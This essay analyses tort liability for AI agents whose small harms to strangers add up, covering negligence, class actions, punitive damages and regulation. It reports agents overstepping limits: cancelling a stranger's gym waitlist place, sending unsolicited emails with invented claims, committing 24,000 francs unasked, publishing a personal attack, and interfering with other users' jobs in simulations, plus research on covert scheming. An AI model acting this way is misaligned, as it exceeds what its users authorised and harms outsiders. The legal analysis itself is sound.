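# Liability for AI agents whose many small harms add up

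## What does it look like when an AI agent's small harms add up?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in outside services, such as by sending email, booking appointments, buying goods or posting comments, without a person approving each step. A chatbot, by contrast, answers when someone types a question. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) explains that agents can work remotely and often unsupervised, and that agents that book travel or read a person's email have become more mainstream.

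An agent can also harm people who have never used one. When the harm is serious, the victim has a reason to sue and a lawyer has a reason to take the case. A lost place in a queue, a minute wasted on an unwanted email or a wrongful $2 charge gives neither of them a reason to act. But an agent service can repeat the same small mistake millions of times, and the total harm may then exceed that of a bad accident even though no victim sues. The company best placed to prevent the harm then has little financial reason to do so. The problem is older than AI. Makers of toxic products, telephone marketers, email spammers and polluters have all caused losses spread thinly over many people, and courts and legislatures have tried various remedies, some more effective than others.

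### The stranger on the waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who used an AI agent to book his gym classes. He ran OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent, on Anthropic's model Claude. The fullest retelling is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Andrew asked for a place in a popular class and got it, and the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that it had already cancelled the reservation of the person in first place to test what the system would accept, which moved Andrew up to third.

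Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The gym's booking software checked permissions inconsistently. It let one customer's agent remove another customer's place, then correctly blocked that agent from acting on the other customer's behalf to restore it. The other customer would have to rejoin at the back of the list, and nobody seems to have told them this. Andrew knew them only by a string of letters and digits, and the most he could do was have the agent report the flaw to the software company, which it did.

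The accounts disagree on whether the agent cancelled the reservation before or after Andrew asked to move up, and the order would matter in court. The Next Web puts the cancellation first. Axios, in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, and the Australian Computer Society (ACS), in *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, put his request first. If the request came first, there is some merit in the view of the security researcher Florian Roth, whom The Next Web cites, that Andrew was asking for a breach whether he knew it or not, because no legitimate feature could have moved him to the front. If the cancellation came first, he had asked only for a gym class. Only the message log could settle the order of events, and Andrew had the log but the stranger did not.

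The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, advised people afterwards to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a human review what they do. Human review would have helped, but limiting the agent to low-risk tasks probably would not have, because booking a gym class was already very low-risk for Andrew, and the loss fell on somebody else.

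### Thank-you notes nobody wanted

Losing one place on one list is a single small harm. The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, provides a clearer case of repetition. It runs agents built on several companies' models, gives each agent its own computer and email account, and lets the public watch. On 22 December 2025, the operators told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome.

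The agents settled on thanking people by email. According to the project's log, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), one agent sent 24 messages on the first day and another sent eleven. The tally of "acts" stood at 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. The log also mentions "hundreds" of unsolicited emails but gives no exact figure. The numbers are best treated as approximate because an AI model wrote the narrative, which carries a warning about possible errors. The log mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, wrote "Stop," and Dan Abramov, a software developer, wrote back that spamming people was not a kindness.

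The angriest response came from Rob Pike, one of the designers of the language Go, who publicly denounced the thank-you note the agent sent him. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced the note through the project's published records. The agent found Pike's address in public code records, and about six minutes passed between the log entry for that find and the one for the sent email.

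Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the team had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. He thought the time wasted was "pretty minimal" but conceded that the team should have made the change sooner, when the agents were writing to organisations for an earlier goal. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents attempted about 300 emails for that goal, most of them containing invented claims, and that only dozens reached a real address.

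Binksmith was probably right about the time. Deleting an email takes seconds, so no recipient would do more than complain. The remedy was only a few lines of instructions, but the operators adopted it only after well-known programmers objected. It was also fairly weak because the operators were relying on the agents to follow the instructions. As Willison pointed out, an agent with free use of a computer could open another email account.

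### Scattered, accumulated and common harm

The AI Village emails are an example of scattered harm, in which one source does a small harm to each of many victims. A shop till that overcharges every customer by five cents is another. The source is known, and the total may be well worth suing over, but each customer has what lawyers call a negative-value claim, a valid claim that costs more to bring than the customer could recover. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), a law review article, gives the reason to expect more scattered harm from AI, which is that a negligently designed algorithm could affect thousands of people, while a negligent doctor harms one patient at a time. Victims of scattered harm need some way to combine their claims.

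In accumulated harm, by contrast, many sources each add a small part to a large harm that one victim suffers. For example, walkers who cut across the corner of a farmer's field each flatten a few stalks, but together they wear a bare path. The owner of a website that automated visitors slow down severely is in much the same position. The farmer has good reason to sue, but no single walker is worth suing, since each can truthfully reply that the path would be there without them. Grouping victims together doesn't help when there is only one. The farmer needs a rule for dividing the damage among the walkers and a way to find them.

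With common harm, many small acts damage something shared, so no particular person is the victim. Litter in a public park, for example, makes the park a little less pleasant for every visitor, but none of them owns it, so a private lawsuit has no obvious plaintiff. Usually a public authority has to act, by fining people or charging for whatever does the damage.

A single practice can cause all three kinds of harm. In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) noted a sharp increase in emails that plainly came from users telling an agent to find 500 writers and video makers and send each a customised plug for a new project. Each such user causes a small nuisance to each of 500 people. Sloan, who gets these messages from many unconnected users, suffers an accumulated harm. Sloan minds the third harm most, which is that sincere people now find it harder to write to strangers about their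 work because recipients have learned to expect fakery. A lawsuit on behalf of one user's 500 recipients would do very little to reduce the messages Sloan gets, since that user may have sent Sloan only one. Compensating every recipient in full would not by itself make strangers' emails believable again.

### When everyone has an agent

In the gym and the AI Village, someone can point to an act that an agent should not have done. Agents can also harm a shared resource when it is hard to point to such an act. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four simulated settings in which several people draw on one limited resource. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients competed for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or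 a booking. Each person had their own goal. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent, with or without a way for the agents to message one another. The team ran 77 scenarios, normally 20 times per arrangement, on up to five models. They kept each request within current models' abilities so that differences in the results would reflect coordination and not skill.

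In all four settings, separate agents that could talk to one another did worse for the group than the coordinator. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as coordinator, while a team of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% with messages and 7% without. The gap was narrower for the code release, where the coordinator achieved 92% and the team 81%. At the clinic, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the coordinator got the urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked in 84.6% of cases, against 70.2% for the team. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did. But at the clinic, teams that didn't exchange messages did as well as or better than teams that did for four of the five models.

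Some of the harm came from inaction. In the computing setting, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Agents also interfered with other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank them without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. This complicates applying tort law, because the user whose job was stopped or shrunk has a grievance while the other users may be better off.

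The shared orders show that there may be little fault to find. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had seen the message by the time it ordered in only 47–67%. The researchers then changed the ordering platform so that no agent could check out with unread messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this change, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without it. Only the platform's owner can make that change, not the users or the companies behind their agents.

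These were simulations with scarcity built in, and an AI model judged whether one agent had consented to another's interference, with no check against human judgement. Those who lost out were users of the same service rather than complete outsiders. So the percentages don't show how often such losses occur in ordinary life. They are better evidence that the arrangement itself can cause them.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which groups of nine agents drew on a shared resource. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in others each saw a different one. The complete set of instructions was identical across the two conditions. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 of eight jobs when their agents saw the same number and 7.25 when they saw different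 ones. Yet the agents requested option A almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 in the first condition and 158 in the second. The agents in the worse groups seem to have bunched together, but individually they hardly behaved differently, so a court looking at any one of them would find nothing wrong.

### Torts, and who might answer for them

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue the wrongdoer in civil court. The usual remedy is damages, money meant to put the victim where they would have been if the wrong had never happened. For the stranger at the gym, that might be the price of a missed class.

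Most accident claims allege negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove a lack of care. A firm that blasts rock with explosives, for instance, generally has to pay for the damage it does to its neighbours, however careful it was. Product liability lets people hurt by defective goods claim from the manufacturer, even if they never dealt with it directly. In many legal systems they do not have to prove that anyone was careless, but they must still prove that the product was defective. For a faulty design, this often depends on whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. Whether an AI agent counts as a product depends on the legal system.

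None of these claims can be brought against the agent. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the Australian technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, as The Next Web reports, and software is not one. The main candidates for liability are the developer, which makes the model or the agent, the deployer, which puts it into service, and the user, who sets it a task. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on another firm's model and a customer asks it for a flight, these are three different parties.

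These roles often overlap. Andrew was the user, but he had also set up the agent himself, so there was no separate deployer between him and the developers of Claude and OpenClaw. Delaney listed a fourth possible defendant, the operator of the vulnerable booking system. At the AI Village, Sage both ran the agents and set their goals. But the emails from the experiment carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running it. Someone who gets an unwelcome message from an agent may not know which of these parties to complain to or sue.

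### How much of this is there?

Reliable counts are scarce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names a measurement of harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment as the first piece of evidence the field needs. The available sources are mostly unsystematic collections of incidents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public sources for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) puts the resulting total at nearly 700, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission. Many of those incidents hurt the agent's own user, who is the person most likely to notice and post about it. The evaluation group METR also keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 24 entries from public documents. Anthropic's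 own reports on its models supplied 21 of them, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes, not how its agents compare with others.

Tests give something closer to a rate. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, but it is unclear how that translates to ordinary use. Small harms to strangers are probably the least well recorded. The gym case came to light because the agent told Andrew what it had done and Andrew spoke to a reporter. Otherwise the stranger would have found their name missing from the list and probably blamed a glitch.

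This example uses invented numbers because data are lacking. Suppose an agent service performs 100 million tasks a month, and one task in a hundred costs an outsider $2. That makes 12 million incidents and $24 million of harm a year. The developer could add a safeguard, meaning any feature or practice that makes an agent less likely to harm outsiders or makes the harm easier to trace or undo, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it cancels anything belonging to someone else. Suppose the safeguard costs $3 million a year and would prevent 80% of the harm, or $19.2 million. It is worth having when everyone's gains and losses are counted, but a developer that never pays for any of the harm saves $3 million a year by leaving it out. This result depends on the invented error rate. If only one task in a thousand caused harm, the same safeguard would prevent $1.92 million of harm a year,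 which is less than it costs.

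## Why does ordinary tort law leave small losses uncompensated?

The outsiders in the invented example lose $24 million a year between them, but no single incident costs anyone more than $2. Suing over $2 isn't worth the expense, and even if suing were free, a court might decide that a loss of that size or kind isn't a legal injury. A cheaper procedure would address the expense, but it would not require a court to compensate a loss that isn't a legal injury.

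### Claims that cost more than they can win

Suppose an agent's mistake costs a stranger a $2 fee, and a small claims court charges $50 to open a case. The court may order the loser to refund the $50, but the stranger won't be paid for the afternoon spent at the hearing. Even if certain to win, the stranger would lose more by suing than they would recover, which makes this a negative-value claim. Uncertainty about winning gives more claims negative value. A 60% chance of winning $5,000 is worth $3,000 on average, so the claim isn't worth bringing if a lawyer would charge $4,000.

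Even large claims can cost more to litigate than they are worth. Wilf-Townsend's *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* gives the example of a sound claim for $100,000, which is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate but not if it costs $200,000. A plaintiff who blames an algorithm may need internal documents, technical tests and expert witnesses, and a defendant that wants to keep its system secret has good reason to fight every request for evidence. If one firm made the model and another runs the agent, the plaintiff may need evidence from both. A readable log, like the one Andrew had at the gym, would make proof cheaper, but the stranger would first have to learn that it existed.

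Whether a claim is worth bringing also depends on who pays the legal costs. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so someone who wins $100,000 but owes their lawyer $200,000 loses money by suing. In England the loser of a larger case usually pays most of the winner's costs. This can make a strong claim worth bringing, but a victim who loses may have to pay both sides' bills.

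Victims may not sue even when each claim is worth more than it costs to bring. According to a summary reprinted by Public Citizen, a US consumer group, the law professor Keith Hylton finds that without class actions, the probability that any one victim sues falls towards zero as the number of victims grows, because each has a reason to wait for somebody else to go first. *The Class Action Rule* argues that when many people each suffer a small harm, a successful suit brings each of them little, but it makes whoever caused the harm pay for it and so removes the incentive to do it again. A single victim deciding whether to spend $50 on a suit has no reason to count that public benefit.

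### Losses that do not count

An old legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, holds that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A modern English example is *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), in which employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, leaving symptomless scars on the lining of their lungs. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the scars could not support a negligence claim because they did not make the workers appreciably worse off. It also rejected the workers' argument that the scars, the higher risk of disease and their anxiety about it together amounted to an injury, even if none did alone.

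The maxim does not apply everywhere. A landowner can sue a walker who harmlessly crosses a field, though the award is usually a token sum. But a negligence claim requires real damage, and courts are reluctant to count purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The English Court of Appeal allowed the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but refused the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches while the power was off. Lord Denning reasoned that power cuts usually cause many fairly small losses, and that the community should bear them rather than one contractor, for whom the total might be very heavy.

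American courts apply broadly similar limits, with exceptions that vary by state. The stranger on the gym waiting list suffered no injury to body or property, so a negligence claim might well fail even if the lost place had been worth $10,000. Claims for deliberate wrongs face fewer such limits, but they generally depend on what a person intended, so they are hard to apply to an agent's mistake.

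Plaintiffs in American federal courts must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The leading case on how this requirement affects large groups is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, compared consumers' names with a Treasury list of terrorists and others barred from certain transactions, and added a "potential match" alert to the files of those with similar names. Sergio Ramirez discovered his alert when he tried to buy a car. According to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021), he had trouble getting a loan, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday.

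According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the class consisted of 8,185 people whom the alert had misidentified. They claimed that TransUnion had not taken reasonable steps to keep false alerts out of their files, and made two further claims about the format of the letters telling them of the match. A jury awarded them more than $60 million. According to the Supreme Court's account, reproduced in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2021), the appeals court approved an award of about $40 million, or just under $5,000 a person, and the Supreme Court reversed its judgment.

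Only 1,853 people had standing to sue over the false alerts. TransUnion had sent their credit reports to potential lenders, which the Court considered close to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files but could not prove that anyone outside the company had seen it. As the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) summarises the ruling, they had faced only a risk of harm that never materialised, which was not concrete enough for damages. Only Ramirez had shown any harm from the letters. The Court split five to four, in what Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021) calls an unusual alignment. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, would have let people sue over the violation of a right that Congress had given each of them personally.

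The ruling does not set a minimum loss, and someone who has lost $2 has a concrete injury. It excludes people who suffered no effect when a defendant violated their legal rights. If a letting agency's AI agent wrongly marked a million people as bad tenants, the federal courts would probably award damages only to those whose mark had reached a landlord. Congress can set a fixed sum for each violation, known as statutory damages, but plaintiffs in federal court must still show a concrete injury. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so some of these claims may go ahead there.

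### What the developer expects to pay

Suppose a person or firm causes harm *h* and has probability *p* of ending up paying for it. The injurer then expects to pay *p* × *h*. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains that if *p* is one, the injurer faces the same costs as society, which are the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. If *p* is lower, the injurer ignores part of the harm and takes too little care.

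The hypothetical safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts the annual harm from $24 million to $4.8 million. If *p* is the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for, the safeguard reduces its expected damages by *p* × $19.2 million a year. That is more than $3 million only if *p* is above about 16%. If the developer pays for only one loss in a hundred, the safeguard saves $192,000 in damages, so a developer that cares only about cost will leave it out.

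That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer also pays for the harm that the safeguard doesn't prevent. Under negligence, the threshold falls to 12.5% if courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care, because building it would then free the developer from all liability. The lower threshold helps little when *p* is 1%.

Punitive damages are damages above the victim's loss, and courts usually reserve them for outrageous behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, would ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. To make up for that chance, they recommend a total award of *h*/*p*, so that the expected payment, *p* × *h*/*p*, equals *h*. If *p* is 1%, a $2 loss leads to a $200 award. Of the 12 million incidents in a year, 120,000 would lead to payment, and the developer would pay $24 million, which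 equals the harm done. The safeguard would then save the developer $19.2 million and be well worth building.

A court can easily calculate the multiplier if it knows *p*, but *p* is hard to estimate because it depends partly on the number of victims who never noticed their loss and so left no record. If the court estimates *p* at 2% when it is really 1%, the developer pays half of what it should. Craswell (1999) observes in *Deterrence and Damages* that egregious offenders are usually more likely to be punished than marginal ones, so the correct multiplier differs between defendants. He adds that few if any legal systems calculate it case by case. American antitrust law, for example, simply triples the damages.

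Craswell also argues that the multiplier is almost never necessary. If worse behaviour is more likely to be punished, a firm that improves reduces both the expected award and its chance of having to pay one, so a smaller penalty may be enough to make it improve. This argument is good for Craswell's own example, large leaks of toxic waste, but seems weaker for errors so small that hardly anyone looks for them.

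The size of the award also affects *p*. If a $200 award led 10% of victims to claim successfully, the developer would pay $240 million for $24 million of harm. But $200 may still be less than the cost of suing. In that case nobody claims, *p* is zero, and no multiplier can make the developer pay.

American constitutional law would rule out a multiplier of 100 for most ordinary errors. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit the total for a $2 loss to about $20. The Court left room for higher ratios where an especially bad act causes little financial loss, but a careless software error is unlikely to qualify. Calandrillo (2012) thinks the emphasis on bad character is a mistake and would award punitive damages against defendants who have previously escaped liability,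 even if they did nothing egregious. But Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writes that the Court has all but rejected deterrence as a justification in favour of retribution, although state courts and legislatures keep some freedom to pursue deterrence.

It is also unclear how well punitive damages deter in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compares American states with and without them, on measures including accident rates, chemical spills and medical malpractice injuries, and finds no evidence of a significant deterrent effect. The comparison is a weak test of the multiplier because courts do not set awards at *h*/*p*, but it does suggest that an occasional large award is a poor substitute for regular enforcement.

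### Regulating when victims do not sue

If private suits are rare, the state can require precautions in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when firms know their own risks better than officials do, and regulation has it when injurers can't pay or victims won't sue.

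*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a companion paper, expresses this mathematically. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across firms, so it must set one standard for all. Firms with below-average risks then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risks spend too little. Liability gives each firm a reason to match its care to its own risk, but this incentive weakens as the probability of suit falls. Shavell notes that a suit may never come because the harm is difficult to trace to its source or because it is "highly dispersed."

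In the model, liability alone is best if injurers always face suit and can always pay. If liability gives somewhat too weak an incentive, it is best to combine it with regulation. The state can then set a lower regulatory standard than it would without liability, because liability pushes the riskier firms to do more. If suits are very unlikely, liability adds nothing to regulation. An agent service that causes $2 losses looks like this last case, unless some procedure makes suits much more likely.

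Leaving the whole problem to a regulator has drawbacks. The model assumes that every firm obeys the standard, but compliance can be hard to check. In an example from Shavell's 2005 survey, an inspector can easily see whether a factory chimney is tall enough. Checking an agent's behaviour across thousands of outside services would be harder. Shavell also notes that regulation usually controls precautions but not the amount of activity. In the invented example, a rule requiring the safeguard still leaves $4.8 million of harm, for which the developer pays nothing. If the service then doubles in size, that harm doubles too, and the developer still pays nothing, whereas under strict liability the damages it owes would double if enough victims claimed.

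### Should the law ignore trifles?

Some small losses should probably go uncompensated. The classic defence of this view is Baron Bramwell's judgment in *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), in which a man sued a neighbour over smoke from burning bricks. Bramwell thought that people should put up with ordinary domestic nuisances, such as a neighbour burning weeds or making noise during repairs, because they are minor and everyone causes them in turn. He called this a rule of "give and take, live and let live." If households all sued each other over bonfires, they would pass similar sums back and forth and have to pay lawyers as well.

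The worry about waste is sound. Suppose that each $2 claim costs the two sides and the court $100 to handle. Even with the safeguard, there would be 2.4 million incidents a year, and individual suits over all of them would cost $240 million to address $4.8 million of harm. But the safeguard makes society $16.2 million a year better off, since it prevents $19.2 million of harm for $3 million. Another way of making the developer pay would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than $16.2 million a year to run, even if the victims received nothing.

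Reciprocity is a weaker defence for a firm whose software causes millions of small losses. A neighbour who puts up with smoke today may light a bonfire tomorrow, but a stranger harmed by the software imposes no similar loss on its developer. Bramwell himself sided with the man who complained about the brick burning. He also rejected the argument that people who run a profitable activity need not pay for the damage it does because it benefits the public. If the activity does more good than harm, he reasoned, the gains should be large enough to compensate those who lose.

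If everybody used agents, each person would occasionally lose $2 to somebody else's agent and get cheaper services in return. That exchange answers the complaint about unfairness, at least for people who use agents, but it does not justify leaving out the safeguard. A developer can change the software once for all its users, whereas a person who promises to be more careful has to remember every time. If 12 million users each lose $2 a year, and the safeguard would save each of them $1.60 for 25 cents, they would all prefer to buy it, but no user has a reason to sue to get it.

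Lord Denning's argument about the power cable has a similar limit. Spreading the cost of a rare accident across a community may be kinder than ruining one contractor, but a firm that makes the same error a million times a month can predict the cost and include it in its prices.

The case for leaving small losses uncompensated is strongest when preventing them would cost more than the losses themselves. Suppose the agent asked for approval on every task, rather than only before cancelling something that belongs to someone else, and each approval took five seconds. With 1.2 billion tasks a year, users would spend about 1.7 million hours giving approvals. At $20 an hour, that is $33 million of their time to prevent at most $24 million of harm to everyone else.

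## Who answers for an agent's small wrongs: the user, the deployer or the developer?

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant built on another firm's model. A customer asks the assistant for a seat on a coach that is already full. The coach line's website lets one customer cancel another's reservation, as the gym's software did. The assistant cancels a stranger's seat and books it for the customer. The stranger finds out in time, pays $2 to reserve a seat on the next coach and arrives half an hour late.

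The customer, the travel company, the model's developer and the coach line, which left the gap in its website, all played some part in the stranger's loss. To decide which of them was careless, a court would look at what each could have foreseen and done about it. It would also have to decide whether the stranger can recover a purely financial loss at all, which may matter more than the choice of defendant.

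### The customer who asked for a seat

The customer has the best excuse, because people often ask for seats on full coaches in the hope that somebody will drop out, and nothing about the request suggests that a stranger will lose a place. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that a user's responsibility should grow with their capacity to make an informed decision about using the tool. On this view, a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate should share the blame when it is wrong, but the coach customer has less to answer for because they know nothing about the assistant's error rate.

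Other users have weaker excuses. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) discusses several cases in which a person set the goal and the agent chose the means. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In another case, someone gave a coding agent broad freedom to find bugs in other people's software, propose fixes and write a blog. When the maintainer of one project rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator reportedly had not read the post beforehand.

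Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. Heyneman can argue fairly strongly that he never authorised a sponsorship. The coding agent's operator seems to have a weaker case, having allowed the agent to publish without checking what it wrote.

In principle users could prevent most harm by approving every step, but they would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also doubts that monitoring will work well on systems that operate at enormous speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

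### The travel company as employer

If a human clerk at the travel company had wrongfully cancelled the stranger's seat, the company would probably be liable. Under the rule of vicarious liability, employers answer for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and trained those employees carefully. The rule has limits when an employee strays from the job. An employer is usually still liable for a collision if a delivery driver has turned off the route to buy a sandwich (a "detour"), but usually not if the driver has taken the van to the seaside for the day (a "frolic").

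Yao applies this distinction, together with strict product liability, to agents that drift from their instructions without checking back with the user. The booking assistant seems closer to the driver with the sandwich, because it cancelled the seat to do what the customer wanted. But the comparison works badly if a court decides that the agent was on a frolic, because the victim of a frolicking driver can still sue the driver, while nobody can sue the assistant.

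It is also unclear what would count as a tort by software. An employer pays only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would need a standard of care for the assistant itself. Suppose human clerks wrongly cancel a stranger's seat in one booking out of 50, and the assistant does so in one out of 100. Each of the assistant's mistakes may be negligent by the standard of a careful clerk, even though the company halved the harm by switching to it. If the court compares the assistant with other assistants instead, the same mistakes may be ordinary, and the victims would get nothing. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that vicarious liability for AI models faces serious difficulties of this sort. He adds that some proposals that seem to favour negligence are really for strict liability, since they would make people pay for a machine's "negligence"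 even if they were not careless themselves.

A claim that the travel company was itself careless avoids these problems. The company decided what the assistant could do on other firms' websites. It could have tested the assistant on a full coach before releasing it, or allowed it to cancel only reservations in the customer's own name. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior argues that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

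Some deployers pass losses on to their users. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. A contract term like this can settle whether the bank or its customer pays, but it does not bind anyone who has not agreed to it.

### The firm behind the model

Herbosch regards the developer as generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost through its prices. One change to the model could protect strangers from the assistants of every company that uses it. The developer is also more likely than a user to be able to pay, and a class action against it is easier because all the victims can challenge the same decision.

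The developer could probably foresee that a model with access to booking sites would sometimes cancel the wrong thing, but it could not foresee everything that deployers would do with the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that the original developer should pay for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. By the same reasoning, if the travel company switched off a confirmation step that came with the model, the travel company is the better defendant. The case against the developer is stronger if the model came without that step.

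A victim can bring more than one of these claims. American courts can divide responsibility among several careless parties, including the coach line. Nobody would pay lawyers to argue about the percentages over $2, so any division would have to be worked out once for a large group of victims.

### One cancelled seat, or the design behind a million?

The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Courts seldom do the arithmetic explicitly, but the formula covers much of what they weigh.

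In the invented agent service, one task in a hundred costs an outsider $2, so the expected loss per task is 2 cents. If approving a task takes five seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, as before, each approval costs the user nearly 3 cents. A user who lets the agent act without approval is therefore not careless under Hand's test, even if approval would catch every mistake.

The developer, by contrast, is plainly careless if it leaves out the safeguard, which in the same example costs $3 million a year and prevents $19.2 million of harm.

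A court can compare the safeguard's total cost with the total harm it prevents, or it can divide both by the 1.2 billion tasks a year, which gives a cost of a quarter of a cent per task and 1.6 cents of harm prevented. Either way, the developer should have built the safeguard. A defendant might reply that no reasonable firm spends $3 million to save one person $2, but that compares the cost of protecting everybody with the loss of a single plaintiff. The same test applies to the user, who has different precautions available.

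The size of the defendant still matters, because a software safeguard may cost about as much to build for a small service as for a large one. A company with a tenth of the tasks would spend $3 million to prevent $1.92 million of harm, so it could reasonably leave the safeguard out, even though its agent is just as likely to harm any given stranger. If ten such companies build on one developer's model, none of them is careless under Hand's test, but the developer is if it could build the safeguard once for all ten.

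The kind of claim largely determines which of these comparisons a court makes. In a vicarious liability claim, the court looks at the particular act, because the employer answers for what the employee did on that occasion. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court examines the defendant's own conduct. The developer's relevant conduct is designing, testing and releasing the model, and any monitoring afterwards, rather than anything it did on the day the assistant cancelled the seat. The court would therefore naturally judge the design decision.

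American product liability law reaches much the same result. It distinguishes a design defect, which affects every copy of a product, from a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked part in one copy. Herbosch explains that most wrong outputs come from how a developer trained the system, so courts usually treat them as design defects and ask whether the product could reasonably have been safer. Whether product liability applies to AI at all is unsettled. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly covers AI developers.

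One cancelled seat is weak evidence about the agent's design. To apply Hand's test, the stranger needs to know how often the agent makes this mistake, and the best evidence is usually in the developer's records. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. That worry seems especially apt here, because a developer that counts its agent's small errors against strangers creates evidence that could be used against it in court.

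### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Negligence also requires that the harm be foreseeable. A developer can truthfully say that nobody predicted this assistant would find this gap in this coach line's website. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that this answer should not be enough, because it would be unfair to let developers rely on unpredictability that they built in. On this view, an agent's unpredictability results from design choices rather than from the technology itself, since developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability.

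Some American states limit the duty of care by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Abungu proposes that courts there accept broad categories of harm as foreseeable, such as physical injury from a malfunctioning agent. They would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury, so developers would not be liable for outlandish accidents. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil, another scholar of AI liability, also thinks it should be enough that the developer could anticipate the general risk.

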